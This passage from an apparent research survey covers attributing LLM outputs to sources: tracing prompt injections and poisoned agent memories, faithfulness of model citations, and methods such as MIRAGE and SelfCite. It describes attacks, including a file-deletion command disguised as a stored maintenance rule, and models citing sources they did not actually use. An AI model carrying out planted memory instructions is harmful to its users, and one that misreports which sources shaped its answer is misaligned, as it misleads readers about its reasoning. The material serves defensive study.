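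The method also depends on the agent's recorded reasoning, which may not reflect what influenced its actions. When the researchers replaced the links based on this reasoning with time order, accuracy in finding the entry point fell from 91% to 74%.

A removal test can instead remove the user's request. Kawasaki and Lee describe MELON, a defence that repeats each step with the request masked. If the agent still makes the same tool call, something other than the request probably prompted it. MELON doubles the computation for each step, and its alarm doesn't identify the planted passage.

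### Poisoned memories

Many agents also store notes from past sessions and retrieve them later. Wang and colleagues tested AttnTrace on the same healthcare agent used to test TracLLM. AttnTrace found 94% to 100% of the poisoned records, and removing the records it flagged cut the success rates of five attacks from 76–93% to 2–7%.

*MemAudit* (Tan, Yao and colleagues, 2026) adapts leave-one-out to this problem. It deletes one retrieved memory, runs the agent again and measures how much less harmful the result is. It combines this score with a measure of how much each memory contradicts similar ones, then deletes the highest-ranked memories. With GPT-4o, this reduced an attack's success rate from 70% to zero on question answering and from 83% to zero on a task that involved taking actions. Deleting the same number of memories at random had little effect.

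Like other leave-one-out scores, the removal score works less well when text is repeated. Because the agent searches its memory again after each deletion, another poisoned entry can replace the deleted one. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that the score may also work less well when several memories act together, which is one reason they add the second measure. The procedure is also slow, because testing each retrieved memory means repeating the agent's whole run (*DriftGuard*, 2026).

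A poisoned memory may also be a copy. *MemoryDojo* (2026) tracks how an agent that retrieves poisoned text can write it into new or previously harmless entries. Deleting the original leaves these later versions in place, and tracing an action to a later version does not reveal where the text came from.

Investigators therefore have to trace such attacks across sessions. In a case from *Towards Security-Auditable LLM Agents* (2026), an attacker disguised a command to delete files as a maintenance rule, which the agent stored and later carried out. The audit traced the deletion to the stored rule, and the rule to the external input that introduced it. Yao and colleagues tried the same approach on 45 cross-session attacks and found the entry point in more than 85% of them, but they consider the sample too small for a general conclusion.

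## Whether a model's own citations show what it used

Removal tests and attention weights require extra computation or access to the model. A simpler approach is to have the model cite its sources, which is often how AI search answers get their numbered links. The procedures that produce these links do not guarantee that each statement came from the page it links to, though a reader may assume it did.

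### How a model comes to cite

The simplest way to get citations from a model is to ask for them in the prompt. In *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (2023), Gao, Yen and colleagues gave ChatGPT five numbered passages, two worked examples and an instruction to cite the passages in its answer. Instructions for search assistants are stricter. Those in *CITECHOICE* (2026), a study that imitates a commercial AI search product, require the model to search before answering and to cite only sources that the search returned.

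Developers can also train a model to cite. *Training Language Models to Generate Text with Citations via Fine-grained Rewards* (2024) describes one way to do this, and Cohere trained its model Command R+ to cite supplied documents in its answers.

Another option is to add the citations after the answer is finished. A program can find the passage most similar to each sentence, or a language model can read the answer alongside the passages and match them up.

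Even a model that cites as it writes usually puts the reference at the end of the sentence, after it has generated the statement. It can therefore choose a reference by comparing the statement with the passages, whether or not it used any of them to write it.

### Citation recall and precision

Researchers normally score a citation by whether the cited passage supports the statement it is attached to. The standard measures come from ALCE, a benchmark that Gao and colleagues built in 2023 from three sets of 1,000 questions. ALCE checks support with an entailment model, which judges whether one text follows from another.

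Citation recall is the share of sentences that their cited passages, taken together, fully support. A sentence without citations counts as unsupported. Citation precision is the share of citations that are useful. A citation $c$ to a sentence $s$ with the set of citations $C$ counts as irrelevant if

$$\phi(c, s) = 0 \quad \text{and} \quad \phi(C \setminus \{c\}, s) = 1$$

where $\phi$ is 1 if the passages support the sentence and 0 otherwise. In other words, the passage does not support the sentence by itself, and the other citations support it without that passage. If the cited passages together fail to support the sentence, all its citations count as imprecise.

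Suppose a model writes three sentences about the bridge in the earlier example:

| Sentence | Passages cited | Supported? | Precise citations |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bridge opened in 1933. | A (repairs), C (tolls) | Yes | A |
| Drivers pay a toll to cross it. | C (tolls) | Yes | C |
| Its main span is the longest in the country. | D (length of the span) | No | None |

The passages support two of the three sentences, so recall is 0.67. Two of the four citations are precise, so precision is 0.5.

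The precision rule combines the single-passage test with leave-one-out, but applies them to the entailment model's output instead of the answering model's probabilities. It therefore handles duplicates and simple combinations correctly. If two passages each state the whole fact, both count as precise because each supports the sentence alone. If the sentence needs both passages, both count as precise because removing either one breaks the support. But if a sentence needs two facts and cites two passages that state the first and one that states the second, both passages for the first fact count as irrelevant, although the sentence needs one of them.

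Gao and colleagues found that the entailment model agreed fairly well with human judges, matching their verdicts 85.1% of the time on citation recall and 77.6% on citation precision. But using the automatic score to select answers makes the score less reliable. When they sampled four answers to each question and kept the one with the highest automatic citation recall, that score rose by 8.6 points on one dataset, ASQA, while recall as judged by humans rose by only 4.6.

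### Support without influence

One ALCE experiment shows that a passage can support an answer without influencing it. ChatGPT answered each question without seeing any passages, and a program then matched each statement in the answer to the most similar of 100 retrieved passages and cited that passage.

| Dataset | Citation recall, passages in the prompt | Citation recall, cited afterwards | Answer score, passages in the prompt | Answer score, no passages |
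|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASQA (ambiguous factual questions) | 73.6 | 26.7 | 40.4 | 38.3 |
| QAMPARI (questions with lists of answers) | 20.5 | 10.0 | 20.8 | 32.9 |
| ELI5 (how and why questions) | 51.1 | 15.5 | 12.0 | 18.6 |

The answer score measures how much of the reference answer the response contains. On ASQA, the cited passage supported more than a quarter of the sentences even though none of the passages was used to write them, so a reader who checked those citations would have found nothing wrong.

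ChatGPT's answers without passages were also about as good as those with passages on ASQA, and better on the other two datasets. It therefore had enough knowledge stored in its weights to answer many of these questions, and might have relied on that knowledge even when the passages were in the prompt.

Wallat and colleagues call this post-rationalization. The model produces an answer from what it learned in training and then looks for a passage that fits. In the earlier example of Germany's capital, such a citation would look the same as a faithful one. The model might also cite a document about Berlin's nightlife because it contains the word "Berlin".

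### The experiment on Command R+

Wallat and colleagues propose two conditions for a faithful citation. If someone changes the relevant information in the cited document, the model should change its statement or rely on something else, such as another document or its memory. If someone adds irrelevant material and the answer stays the same, the citation should not change. Their experiment tests the second condition.

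The experiment used Command R+, which has 104 billion parameters, and 1,444 questions from Natural Questions. For each question, a search selected five Wikipedia extracts of about 100 tokens. Cohere's standard prompt makes the model predict which extracts are relevant, predict which ones it should cite, write an answer without citations, and then write it again with citations. The model has therefore already written a full answer when it begins adding citations.

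The researchers took a short phrase that the model had attached a citation to, typically two to four tokens such as "Emperor penguin", and appended it to a different document. They then ran the model again and checked whether it cited the altered document for the same phrase. The model has no good reason to cite a document that contains the phrase but states no fact about it.

| Document that received the phrase | Altered examples | Share of tested answers citing it |
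|---|---|---|
| A random document | 1,344 | 12% |
| A document that the model had rated relevant but not cited | 702 | 57% |
| A document that the model had cited for something else | 829 | 55% |

The phrase reappeared in only 63% to 70% of the new answers. The other percentages, such as the 12%, seem to cover just those answers, because the 12% is 116 out of 936, and 936 is about 70% of the 1,344 examples with random documents.

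The paper's experiment shows that a few misplaced words can lead the model to cite a document, which is a serious fault. The paper concludes that up to 57% of citations lack faithfulness, but that figure is the rate at which the model cited a document after someone had tampered with it. It doesn't measure how often the model's ordinary citations misreport what it used.

The two rates could differ in either direction. A model might draw its answer from the right document and then choose a citation by matching words. It would fail the test even though its original citation named the document it had used. Another model might answer from knowledge stored in its weights and cite whichever document best supports the answer. It would pass, because a stray phrase does not make a document better evidence, yet its citations would not show where its answers came from.

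The gap between 12% and 57% also suggests that Command R+ did more than match words, because it was much more likely to cite the phrase in a document it had already considered relevant. Wallat and colleagues note that the test assumes the added text does not change how the model produces its answer, and that checking this would require looking inside the model.

### A repetition with a control

Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the experiment on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and added a control without the planted words. They allowed exactly one citation per sentence and planted four consecutive words from it.

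In one case, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about Ledger. The researchers then added the words "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman television episode. The model gave the same answer but cited the plot summary, even though the Ledger article was still in the context.

The control measures how often the model would have cited the altered passage anyway. For a passage the model had not cited, this rate is zero by design, because deleting the four words restores the original prompt, and the model always gives the same answer to the same prompt. For a passage taken from a different question, Khan and Bhuyan had to measure the rate, which was only 0.2% across all the models they tested. The table shows how far planting raised the citation rate above the control for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

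| Dataset | Statements | Words added to an uncited passage | Words added to a passage from another question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 371 | 14.0 points | 10.8 points |
| QAMPARI | 319 | 9.1 points | 4.4 points |
| HAGRID (Wikipedia questions) | 433 | 14.8 points | 7.6 points |
| RAGTruth (web text) | 864 | 2.9 points | 2.1 points |

The control mattered most for passages that the model had already cited for another sentence. The model cited these passages somewhere in its answer 100% of the time without planting, because the researchers had chosen them for having a citation, and 79% to 90% of the time after planting. But planting raised the rate at which the model cited them specifically for the statement in question by 10.6 to 19.7 points.

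The control does not explain why Command R+ followed the planted words so much more often, since the control rate for an uncited passage should be close to zero for that model too. The difference may come from the models or from the rules of the experiments. Khan and Bhuyan counted every statement, including those whose planted words did not reappear. They also allowed only one citation per sentence, so Qwen had to give up its original citation to cite the altered passage, while Command R+ could cite both.

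Khan and Bhuyan describe their result as roughly one unfaithful citation in seven on Wikipedia questions, but as with Command R+, the figure measures how easily planted words can move a citation. They also acknowledge that a model told to answer only from the passages might have some reason to cite the altered passage, since it contains the words of the statement. They did not check by hand how often this applies.

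They then tested three search agents that other researchers had trained from the same Qwen model, using reinforcement learning that rewards correct final answers. None was measurably better at resisting the planted words, and one, R-Search, was 3 points worse on RAGTruth. The samples were large enough to detect a change of about 7 points, so smaller improvements remain possible. The agents also had to work from five fixed passages and could not search as they were trained to. The result still makes sense, because a reward for correct answers does not depend on whether the model cites the passage it used.

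### How a model decides to cite

van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, looked for the cause inside Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They gave the model a one-sentence document and a simple question, such as what the capital of Uganda is. In one run the document contained the answer, and in the other it stated a similar fact about something else. The instructions were to cite the document if it was relevant and otherwise to answer from memory without a citation.

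The researchers then copied internal values from one run into the other, a technique called activation patching, and measured how this changed the model's tendency to start a citation rather than end the sentence. The values at the word "Uganda" in the question had a large effect, even though the question was identical in both runs. Those values apparently encoded the fact that the same name appeared in the document. The values at the answer itself were not among those with the largest effects. Van Dort and Heuss conclude that the process that determines whether the model cites may run alongside the one that produces the answer.

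Increasing the output of the components that favoured citation by 20% restored more than 90% of missing citations, with almost no effect on the answers. This is good evidence that those components affect citation.

The experiment is weaker evidence for the paper's claim that the model relies on a shallow shortcut. A matching name was a reliable sign that the document contained the answer, so a careful reader could have used it too. A document that mentions Uganda but not its capital would be a better test. The experiment also used only one document at a time, so it reveals little about how a model chooses between several. When the researchers tried the same adjustment on HotpotQA, the model cited exactly the right documents in 2.4% of cases, up from 0.1%.

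### MIRAGE: citations from the model's internals

Qi, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *Model Internals-based Answer Attribution for Trustworthy Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, propose a method called MIRAGE that does not rely on the references a model writes. It compares the model's predictions with and without the context at each token of the answer:

$$m_i = \text{KL}\bigl(P_i^{\text{ctx}} \,\|\, P_i^{\text{no ctx}}\bigr) = \sum_t P_i^{\text{ctx}}(t)\log\frac{P_i^{\text{ctx}}(t)}{P_i^{\text{no ctx}}(t)}$$

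Here $P_i^{\text{ctx}}$ and $P_i^{\text{no ctx}}$ are the two distributions over possible next tokens. A high value means the context changed the prediction. MIRAGE selects the tokens with high values and uses gradients to find the context tokens to which those predictions are most sensitive. It then cites the documents that contain those context tokens.

Comparison with an empty context can reveal knowledge stored in the model's weights. If the model would have generated "Berlin" anyway, the two distributions should be similar. However, the standard cutoff is one standard deviation above the average value within the same answer, so an answer that hardly depends on the context can still have a few tokens above the cutoff, and MIRAGE will cite documents for them.

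Qi and colleagues compared MIRAGE with human labels on 1,144 examples in five languages. Its citation decisions matched the labels 83.4% of the time, or 86.7% when the researchers set the cutoff using 142 labelled examples. An entailment model with 11 billion parameters reached 84.2% after machine translation into English and 68.0% without it. But the annotators judged whether each document supported the answer, so the match does not show how well MIRAGE identifies the documents that influenced it. Setting the cutoff with such labels also adjusts MIRAGE towards detecting support.

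To compare MIRAGE with self-citation, Qi and colleagues had two models answer ELI5 questions and cite their sources. They then removed the citations and had MIRAGE produce new ones for the same answers. An entailment model scored both sets using the ALCE measures.

| Model | Citations from | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B | The model itself | 41.4 | 24.3 | 30.6 |
| Zephyr 7B | MIRAGE | 44.7 | 46.5 | 45.6 |
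| Llama 2 7B | The model itself | 37.9 | 19.8 | 26.0 |
| Llama 2 7B | MIRAGE | 26.2 | 29.1 | 27.6 |

In this comparison, MIRAGE had much better recall but, with Llama 2, lower precision. Much of the gain in recall probably comes from adding citations to more sentences, since every sentence without one counts as zero. In a preliminary test on the same dataset, Zephyr left 54.5% of its sentences without a citation and Llama 2 left 62.4%. Newer models follow citation instructions better, so the gap would probably be smaller today. The comparison does not measure how often MIRAGE and the models cited the same documents.

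The paper also describes individual cases where the two differ. In an answer about library alarms, Zephyr wrote one sentence about desensitizing a book at checkout and another about sensitizing it again on its return, and cited nothing for either. MIRAGE cited the document that explains this process, and the entailment model gave the same result.

In another answer to the same question, Zephyr wrote that entering a code on the keypad can prevent false alarms, citing a document that explains that the code stops the siren once it has gone off. MIRAGE cited nothing. Qi and colleagues count this as a success for MIRAGE because the document does not support the sentence. But the model may well have misread the document, as it misread passage A in the bridge example. If so, the self-citation correctly named the passage that influenced the answer, and MIRAGE missed it. This is more plausible because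 another sampled answer correctly said that a password can cancel the alarm, and MIRAGE traced that statement to the same document. Removing the document and measuring the probability of the false sentence would help determine whether the document influenced it.

MIRAGE requires two forward passes and one backward pass for each selected token, so long answers with many selected tokens take more computation. It also needs access to the model's internals. Qi and colleagues tested it only on models with up to 7 billion parameters.

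### Citations in deployed assistants

Audits of commercial products mostly examine which sources a product chooses and whether they support its statements. *DeepTRACE* (Venkit, Mao and colleagues, 2025) tested AI search engines and "deep research" agents, which search at length and write reports. The products included Perplexity, Copilot, Gemini and versions based on GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. The sources these systems listed did not support large fractions of their statements.

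*Verified Misguidance* (2026) summarizes earlier audits with similar findings. In one, only 51.5% of cited statements were fully supported, although that figure appears to date from 2023 and the products have changed a lot since. Other studies it covers found that people trust an answer more when it has more citations, whether or not the citations support it.

A citation can also be accurate but lead to a poor source. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) submitted 712 questions about politics, health and the environment to four AI search engines and found that they cited some pages a detection tool classed as AI-generated.

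*Sources of Truth* (2026) found large differences in how often models search. Three models each received 380 mental health queries through their developer interfaces. Perplexity's Sonar searched every time, Gemini 3.5 Flash returned search data for 88.2% of requests, and GPT-5.4 mini searched for only 50.3%. When GPT-5.4 mini did not search, its answers had no citations but still averaged more than 1,300 characters. Leaving out citations is better than post-rationalization in one respect, because it avoids naming a source that the model never used. Wallat and colleagues argue that a model answering from memory should cite either itself or nothing.

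The same study shows why tests on a model may not apply to the product built on it. GPT-5.4 mini cited 31 websites in the whole audit, while ChatGPT cited 641 in English alone.

Citations also do not list everything a product has read. *From Prompt to Recommendation* (2026) points to earlier research that distinguishes the pages a system apparently visited from those it cited. A page the system read but did not cite could have shaped the answer, and the user would have no way to know.

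These audits do not establish which pages influenced the answers. To test that, an auditor would have to remove a page from the retrieved text and run the model again, which users of a commercial product usually cannot do. *CITECHOICE* avoids this problem by imitating a product's answering step with saved copies of the sources. The researchers can then control what the model reads, but they are not studying the product itself.

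### Assigning sources after the answer

Some recent systems add citations only after writing the answer. *MEGAMEM* (Song, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for searching very large collections of company documents. MegaMem retrieves up to five documents, and GPT-5.4 answers from extracts of them. GPT-5.4 then receives a separate prompt containing the finished answer and the same extracts, with an instruction to list only the documents that directly support a claim in the answer. The program removes from the list any document that was not supplied.

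On the 500 questions of EnterpriseRAG-Bench, this step reduced the average number of reported documents from 5.00 to 2.31. It could not affect answer quality, because the answers were already written. A shorter list gives readers fewer documents to check.

It is less clear whether the step keeps the right documents. On 400 of the questions, the share of reported documents that the benchmark judged invalid fell only from 77.4% to 76.0%. If these shares applied to the average list, it would contain about 1.1 valid documents before the step and about 0.6 after. The step would then have done little better than removing documents at random. This estimate is rough because it combines averages from different sets of questions, but the figures do not support the claim by Song and colleagues that the step mainly removes unused or unsupported sources.

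The prompt tells GPT-5.4 not to cite related documents that went unused. However, the model has only the answer and the extracts, so it can judge whether an extract supports the answer but can only guess whether the extract influenced it.

### When self-citation is enough

For many purposes, a citation only needs to support the answer. Someone who wants to know whether a medicine is safe during pregnancy needs a reliable page that confirms the answer, and the page is just as useful if the model generated the answer from its training and found the page afterwards. A method that measured influence perfectly might give this reader no citation, because removing the page would not have changed the answer.

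Self-citation also needs little computation, because a reference adds only a few tokens to the answer. It works on closed models that provide neither probabilities nor internals, and users already know how to follow a numbered link. Capable models can do it well, although the tests of TracLLM showed that planted text can mislead them.

A developer can't rely on a model's own citations to find out why an answer was wrong. A model that misread one passage may cite another that looks more suitable, or cite nothing. The developer could then correct the wrong document or conclude that the error came from training.

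A developer can detect some of these cases with a few forward passes, by measuring the answer's probability with the full context, without the cited passages, and with no context. If removing the cited passages makes the answer much less likely, at least one of them influenced it. If the answer stays likely with no context, the model probably learned it in training. If it stays likely without the cited passages but not with no context, an uncited passage was enough to produce it, perhaps because that passage repeats the same fact. SelfCite, a method for training models to cite, uses similar removal tests to decide which citations to reward.

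## SelfCite: training citations with removal tests

*SelfCite* (Chuang, Cohen-Wang and colleagues, 2025) trains models to cite by using the results of removal tests as a reward. Each citation is scored with the probabilities that the model itself assigns to its statements when part of the context is missing, so the training requires no human labels or separate judge.

### Two tests in one reward

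SelfCite numbers every sentence in the context, and after each statement the model writes the numbers of the sentences it cites. Let $r$ be a statement, $C$ the full context and $E$ the set of cited sentences. The first term of the reward measures how far the statement's log-probability falls without the cited sentences:

$$\text{Drop}(E) = \log p(r \mid C) - \log p(r \mid C \setminus E)$$

This is a leave-one-out score that treats all the cited sentences as one passage. The second term measures how well the log-probability holds up when the context contains only the cited sentences:

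$$\text{Hold}(E) = \log p(r \mid E) - \log p(r \mid C)$$

A value near zero means the cited sentences are enough to produce the statement, and a strongly negative value means they are missing something. Both terms keep the question and the earlier part of the answer in place.

The reward is the sum of the two. The log-probability under the full context cancels out:

$$\text{Reward}(E) = \log p(r \mid E) - \log p(r \mid C \setminus E)$$

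Scoring a citation therefore takes two forward passes, one of them usually very short. Chuang and colleagues give the example of a question about why cacti have spines. The model's statement has a probability of 0.97 with the full context, 0.98 with only the cited sentences and 0.01 without them. The drop is 4.57 and the hold is 0.01, so the reward is 4.58.

The earlier example about who is taller shows how less suitable citations affect the reward. The model's statement has a probability of 0.9 when the context includes both sentences it needs, and 0.1 otherwise. Suppose the context also contains eight unrelated sentences.

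| Sentences cited | Probability with only these | Probability without these | Drop | Hold | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of the two needed | 0.1 | 0.1 | 2.20 | −2.20 | 0 |
| Both | 0.9 | 0.1 | 2.20 | 0 | 2.20 |
| Both, plus all eight unrelated ones | 0.9 | 0.1 | 2.20 | 0 | 2.20 |
| One unrelated sentence | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | −2.20 | −2.20 |

The first citation is necessary but not sufficient, so the hold term cancels what the drop term adds to its score. The third includes unnecessary sentences that a reader would still have to check, yet it scores as high as the ideal citation.

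The hold term also helps with repeated evidence. In the release-date example, the drop term is the same for a page with the date and an unrelated page, but the hold term differs, so the rewards are 0 and −2.20 respectively. However, citing all five pages earns 2.20, because the date becomes unlikely only when all five are removed. The reward thus favours citing every copy of a fact, although one is enough for the reader.

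### Choosing the best of ten citations

The simplest way to use the reward is best-of-N sampling, which requires no training. The model first writes its answer, then generates ten alternative citations for each statement. Many of the ten are repeats, leaving an average of 4.8 different citations to choose from. The system keeps the citation with the highest reward and leaves the wording of the answer unchanged.

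In one published example, a statement draws on sentences 302, 303 and 306. The model's first citation left out 302 and wrongly included 305. A sampled citation corrected both errors, but its reward was only 0.578, compared with 0.547 for the first. With a margin this small, other effects of removing text could give the wrong citation the higher reward.

Because padding a citation carries no penalty, Chuang and colleagues exclude any citation longer than 384 tokens, unless it is a single sentence. Removing this limit raised the average citation length across all test datasets from 93 to 122 tokens. On HotpotQA, citation recall rose slightly, from 67.2 to 67.9, but precision fell from 81.0 to 79.3. A limit of 512 tokens worked about as well as 384. With a limit of 256, citations were hardly longer than the original model's, yet F1 was 2.3 points higher, so most of that gain can't come from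 citing more text.

### Training on the better citations

Best-of-N sampling slows every answer, so Chuang and colleagues also trained the model to produce the better citations directly. They had the model answer 2,000 document-question pairs, then paired each answer with a copy that had the best-of-N citations. They trained the model on these pairs with SimPO, which makes the copy with the better citations more likely relative to the original. SimPO is a variant of direct preference optimization that doesn't need a second, fixed copy of the model, which frees memory for long documents.

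The best-of-N citations tend to be slightly longer, so the model can learn to cite more sentences instead of better ones. SelfCite prevents this by adding random nearby sentences to the rejected citation until both citations cover the same number of sentences. With this balancing, citation F1 on HotpotQA was 71.5. Without it, F1 was 60.5, below the untrained model's 64.1, and citations averaged 153 tokens across all the datasets.

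Training on 8,000 examples instead of 2,000 reduced F1 to 65.9 and lengthened citations to 158 tokens, even with balancing. Chuang and colleagues attribute this to the model drifting away from the answers in the training pairs. Generating new pairs after each round of 2,000 examples worked better, and scores kept rising over three rounds.

### Results on LongBench-Cite

The main test was LongBench-Cite, which covers question answering, summarization and general requests about long documents in English and Chinese. GPT-4o judges whether the cited sentences support each statement fully, partly or not at all, and whether each cited passage is relevant. The starting model was LongCite-8B, a version of Llama-3.1-8B that other researchers had trained on 45,000 examples with citations. Closed models had produced those citations, so only the second stage of training used no outside labels.

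| System | Average citation F1 | Tokens per citation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, prompted to cite | 65.6 | 220 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet, prompted to cite | 67.2 | 132 |
| ContextCite on Llama-3.1-8B, 256 removals | 68.9 | 101 |
| LongCite-8B | 73.8 | 84 |
| LongCite-8B with best-of-N | 77.5 | 93 |
| LongCite-8B with SimPO | 77.9 | 106 |
| LongCite-8B with SimPO, then best-of-N | 79.1 | 95 |
| Claude Citations | 81.3 | 89 |

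Using both methods gives the largest gain, 5.3 points. Training alone gives 4.1 points and barely changes answer correctness, which rises from 69.6 to 69.8.

The comparison with GPT-4o and Claude 3 Sonnet is weak evidence about today's closed models, since both are old and learned the citation format only from a prompt with one example. Claude Citations, a service Anthropic launched in January 2025, is a stronger baseline. Running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, it scored higher than SelfCite overall, but only because of DuReader, a Chinese dataset, where it scored 93.2 and SelfCite scored 80.3. On the other four datasets, SelfCite averaged 78.8 and Claude Citations 78.3.

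Chuang and colleagues tested each term separately by using it to choose among the same sampled citations for HotpotQA. The drop term raised F1 from 64.1 to 66.6, the hold term to 67.0, and the two together to 68.8. Choosing the longest citation gave 65.1, and choosing the one with the highest probability under the model gave 63.4.

On eight A100 GPUs, LongCite-8B took 24 seconds per answer. Best-of-N sampling took 149 seconds to generate the alternatives and another 34 to score them. The trained model took 26 seconds, so training once and skipping the sampling makes sense for most uses.

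Researchers without labelled citations can start from ContextCite. Chuang and colleagues used it to add citations to 11,000 answers from Llama-3.1-8B, then trained the same model on them, which gave an F1 of 65.7. SimPO and best-of-N raised this to 71.5, still below the LongCite-8B starting point.

### Influence or support?

Chuang and colleagues argue that a citation should identify the text a model used, and their reward measures how much the cited text influenced the answer. On LongBench-Cite, however, GPT-4o judges whether the cited text supports the answer. The higher scores therefore show that the trained model cites supporting sentences more reliably, but not whether its citations better identify what influenced the answer.

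Support and influence usually coincide in this benchmark. ContextCite selects citations only by influence, yet its citations scored higher on support than those of GPT-4o or Claude 3 Sonnet. A model could therefore get most of the reward by learning to find supporting sentences. Chuang and colleagues also tried replacing the removal reward with one based on an entailment model, keeping the rest of the training the same. The removal reward gave better results on LongBench-Cite, so it is a good way to train for support, whatever its effect on influence.

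The two rewards differ when a model misreads its source. In the bridge example, suppose the wrong answer "1987" has a probability of 0.80 with only passage A in the context and 0.08 with passage A removed. Citing passage A then receives a reward of 2.30, although the passage does not support the answer. An entailment model would give the citation a reward of zero. If SelfCite training teaches a model to report influence, the model should cite passage A here, but if it only teaches the model to find support, the model would cite nothing or choose a passage that looks more suitable.

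The lesson may not carry over to such cases, because misreadings are probably rare in the training data and the model can still choose its citations by comparing texts. Citing can also change without the answer changing. Van Dort and Heuss reduced the output of components involved in citing by 40%, which removed 9 of 13 unwarranted citations with only a minor loss of accuracy. SelfCite training may similarly change how the model selects sentence numbers without changing how it produces statements. That would not be a problem if the selected numbers predicted the results of removal tests, but this needs to be checked.

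One check would remove the cited sentences from new documents and compare the drop for the model before and after training. The comparison should also remove an equal amount of text that a judge selected as supporting the answer, because longer citations produce larger drops and supporting sentences usually affect the answer. The test would have to use the trained model without best-of-N sampling, which already selects citations by their removal effects. A second check would repeat the planted-words experiment on LongCite-8B with and without SelfCite training. If the trained model followed the planted words less often, its citations would at least depend less on matching phrases.

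### Statements the model could make anyway

The reward barely separates right citations from wrong ones when the model can produce a fact without the source. Suppose a model gives "Berlin" a probability of 0.99 with a document that names the capital of Germany and 0.98 without it. Citing that document gets a reward of 0.01, and citing an article about Berlin's nightlife gets −0.01. The right citation still scores higher, but the gap is so small that a slight disturbance from deleting text could reverse the order.

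Trinh and colleagues raise this objection to removal-based scores in general. In their example, a documentation passage correctly states that a function works in version 1 of the pandas programming library. If a model learned this in training, the passage may get a low score, and a system that filters by score could discard the evidence a user needs to verify the answer.

The damage to SelfCite should be more limited, because the reward only compares citations for the same statement. A low reward does not teach the model to leave "Berlin" uncited, since an empty citation would also earn −0.01. But the training pairs for well-known facts are mostly noise. A developer could drop pairs with nearly equal rewards, but the model would then get no practice citing such facts. Scoring the citations with a smaller model that cannot produce those facts without the documents would favour the right document,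 but it would measure the smaller model's reliance on the documents. A reward based on whether the cited text supports the statement avoids the problem, because it does not depend on any model's prior knowledge.

### Other ways to train citations

*DR Tulu* (2025) trains a deep research model with a reward based on how well citations support the answer. A language model judge splits the answer into claims and gives each cited claim 1, 0.5 or 0 points, depending on whether the cited extracts support it fully, partly or not at all. If a claim has no citations, the judge decides whether it needed any. *DR Tulu* calls this faithfulness, but the judge only compares texts, so the reward doesn't test which text the model used to write the answer.

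*RSAT* (2026) trains small models to cite table cells and also uses a faithfulness reward. Without that reward, the faithfulness score of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model fell from 0.977 to 0.117, although its citations still pointed to real cells. This shows that correctly formatted citations can be close to random. The drop is weaker evidence about influence, because the reward was meant to raise that same score. *RSAT* also needs a separate brevity reward to prevent over-citation, much as SelfCite needs its length limit.

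Yu, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *C2-Cite*, changed how the model represents a citation. An ordinary model treats a marker such as "[2]" as a few symbols with no fixed connection to the second document. C2-Cite gives each document a single marker token, whose embedding $c_i$ (the list of numbers that represents it in the model) is the average of the embeddings of the document's tokens. A small classifier decides at each position whether to write a word or a citation. For a citation, the model converts its internal state into a vector $z$ and chooses document $i$ with probability

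$$p_i = \frac{\exp(c_i \cdot z)}{\sum_k \exp(c_k \cdot z)}$$

Another part of the training makes the words after a marker attend to it.

With Llama-3-8B, C2-Cite had an average citation F1 of 53.2 on the three ALCE datasets, compared with 50.3 for the best rival and 32.8 for ordinary training on the same data. Its average score for answer correctness was 24.3, compared with 20.7 and 22.1 respectively. When Yu and colleagues replaced the document averages with ordinary marker embeddings, F1 on the ASQA dataset fell from 75.3 to 48.8. These figures can't be compared with SelfCite's, which come from a different benchmark and from citations of single sentences.

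The evaluation measured support and answer correctness but included no removal test. The design gives little reason to expect the citations to identify which documents influenced the answer, because the model chooses a document by its similarity to an internal state. An average of token embeddings also ignores word order, so "Alice is taller than Bob" and "Bob is taller than Alice" have the same average. The marker gives the cited document a new way to influence the text that follows, but the statement the citation belongs to has already been written.

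Khan and Bhuyan propose training models against post-rationalization. During reinforcement learning, the program would copy a few words of the model's answer into a passage the model had not cited, run the model again and penalize it if the citation moved to the altered passage. This requires no judge and, unlike SelfCite's reward, doesn't depend on the probability of the statement, so it would also work for facts the model can state without the passages. They have not yet trained a model this way. Their experiments always added the words at the end of a passage, and a model trained on such examples might learn to ignore the last few words. Even if the words were added at random positions, a model could avoid the penalty by citing whichever passage best supports each statement, whether or not it had used that passage.

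## Detecting claims that the retrieved text does not support

Training can improve a model's citations, but some statements have no support in the context. Several methods try to detect these by measuring how much the answer depended on the context. Detection is difficult because a statement can depend heavily on a passage and still be wrong, or be right while barely depending on the context.

### Four combinations of influence and support

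The retrieved text can influence a statement, support it, do both, or do neither. The table gives an example of each case and shows how much the statement's log-probability falls when the evaluator removes the most influential passage.

| Case | Statement | Relevant text | Drop | Does the text support it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grounded | The main span is 280 metres long. | Passage D gives this length. | 3.86 | Yes |
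| Misread | The bridge opened in 1987. | Passage A says it closed for repairs in 1987. | 2.30 | No |
| Known from training and matched by the text | The capital of Germany is Berlin. | A document names Berlin as the capital. | 0.01 | Yes |
| Unsupported by anything in the context | John Marsh designed the bridge. | No passage names the designer. | 0 | No |

A detector that flags statements that the retrieved text barely influenced would catch the invented designer. But it would also flag Berlin, which is correct and confirmed by the document, and it would miss the false date. A different cutoff can't fix this, because the false date scores far higher than Berlin. Repeated evidence adds to the problem, since a date that appears on five pages can have a leave-one-out score of zero for every page.

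A support check flags the false date and the designer and passes the other two statements. It does not show that the model misread a passage when it gave the date but invented the designer's name. An evaluator with both results can tell all four cases apart.

The evaluator still has to decide how much text to check each statement against. The whole context includes any passage that supports the statement, but it may also contain a lot of distracting text. Using only the most influential passages makes a misreading easier to see. But if the model had already learned a fact in training, the document that confirms it may not be among those passages, and the check would then reject a correct statement.

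### ContextCite's verification experiment

Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested the second option in 2024. They had Llama-3-8B judge its own answers to 1,000 questions each from HotpotQA and Natural Questions, as follows:

1. The model answers the question from the full context, with a single word or phrase where possible.
2. ContextCite scores the sentences of the context, using 256 forward passes.
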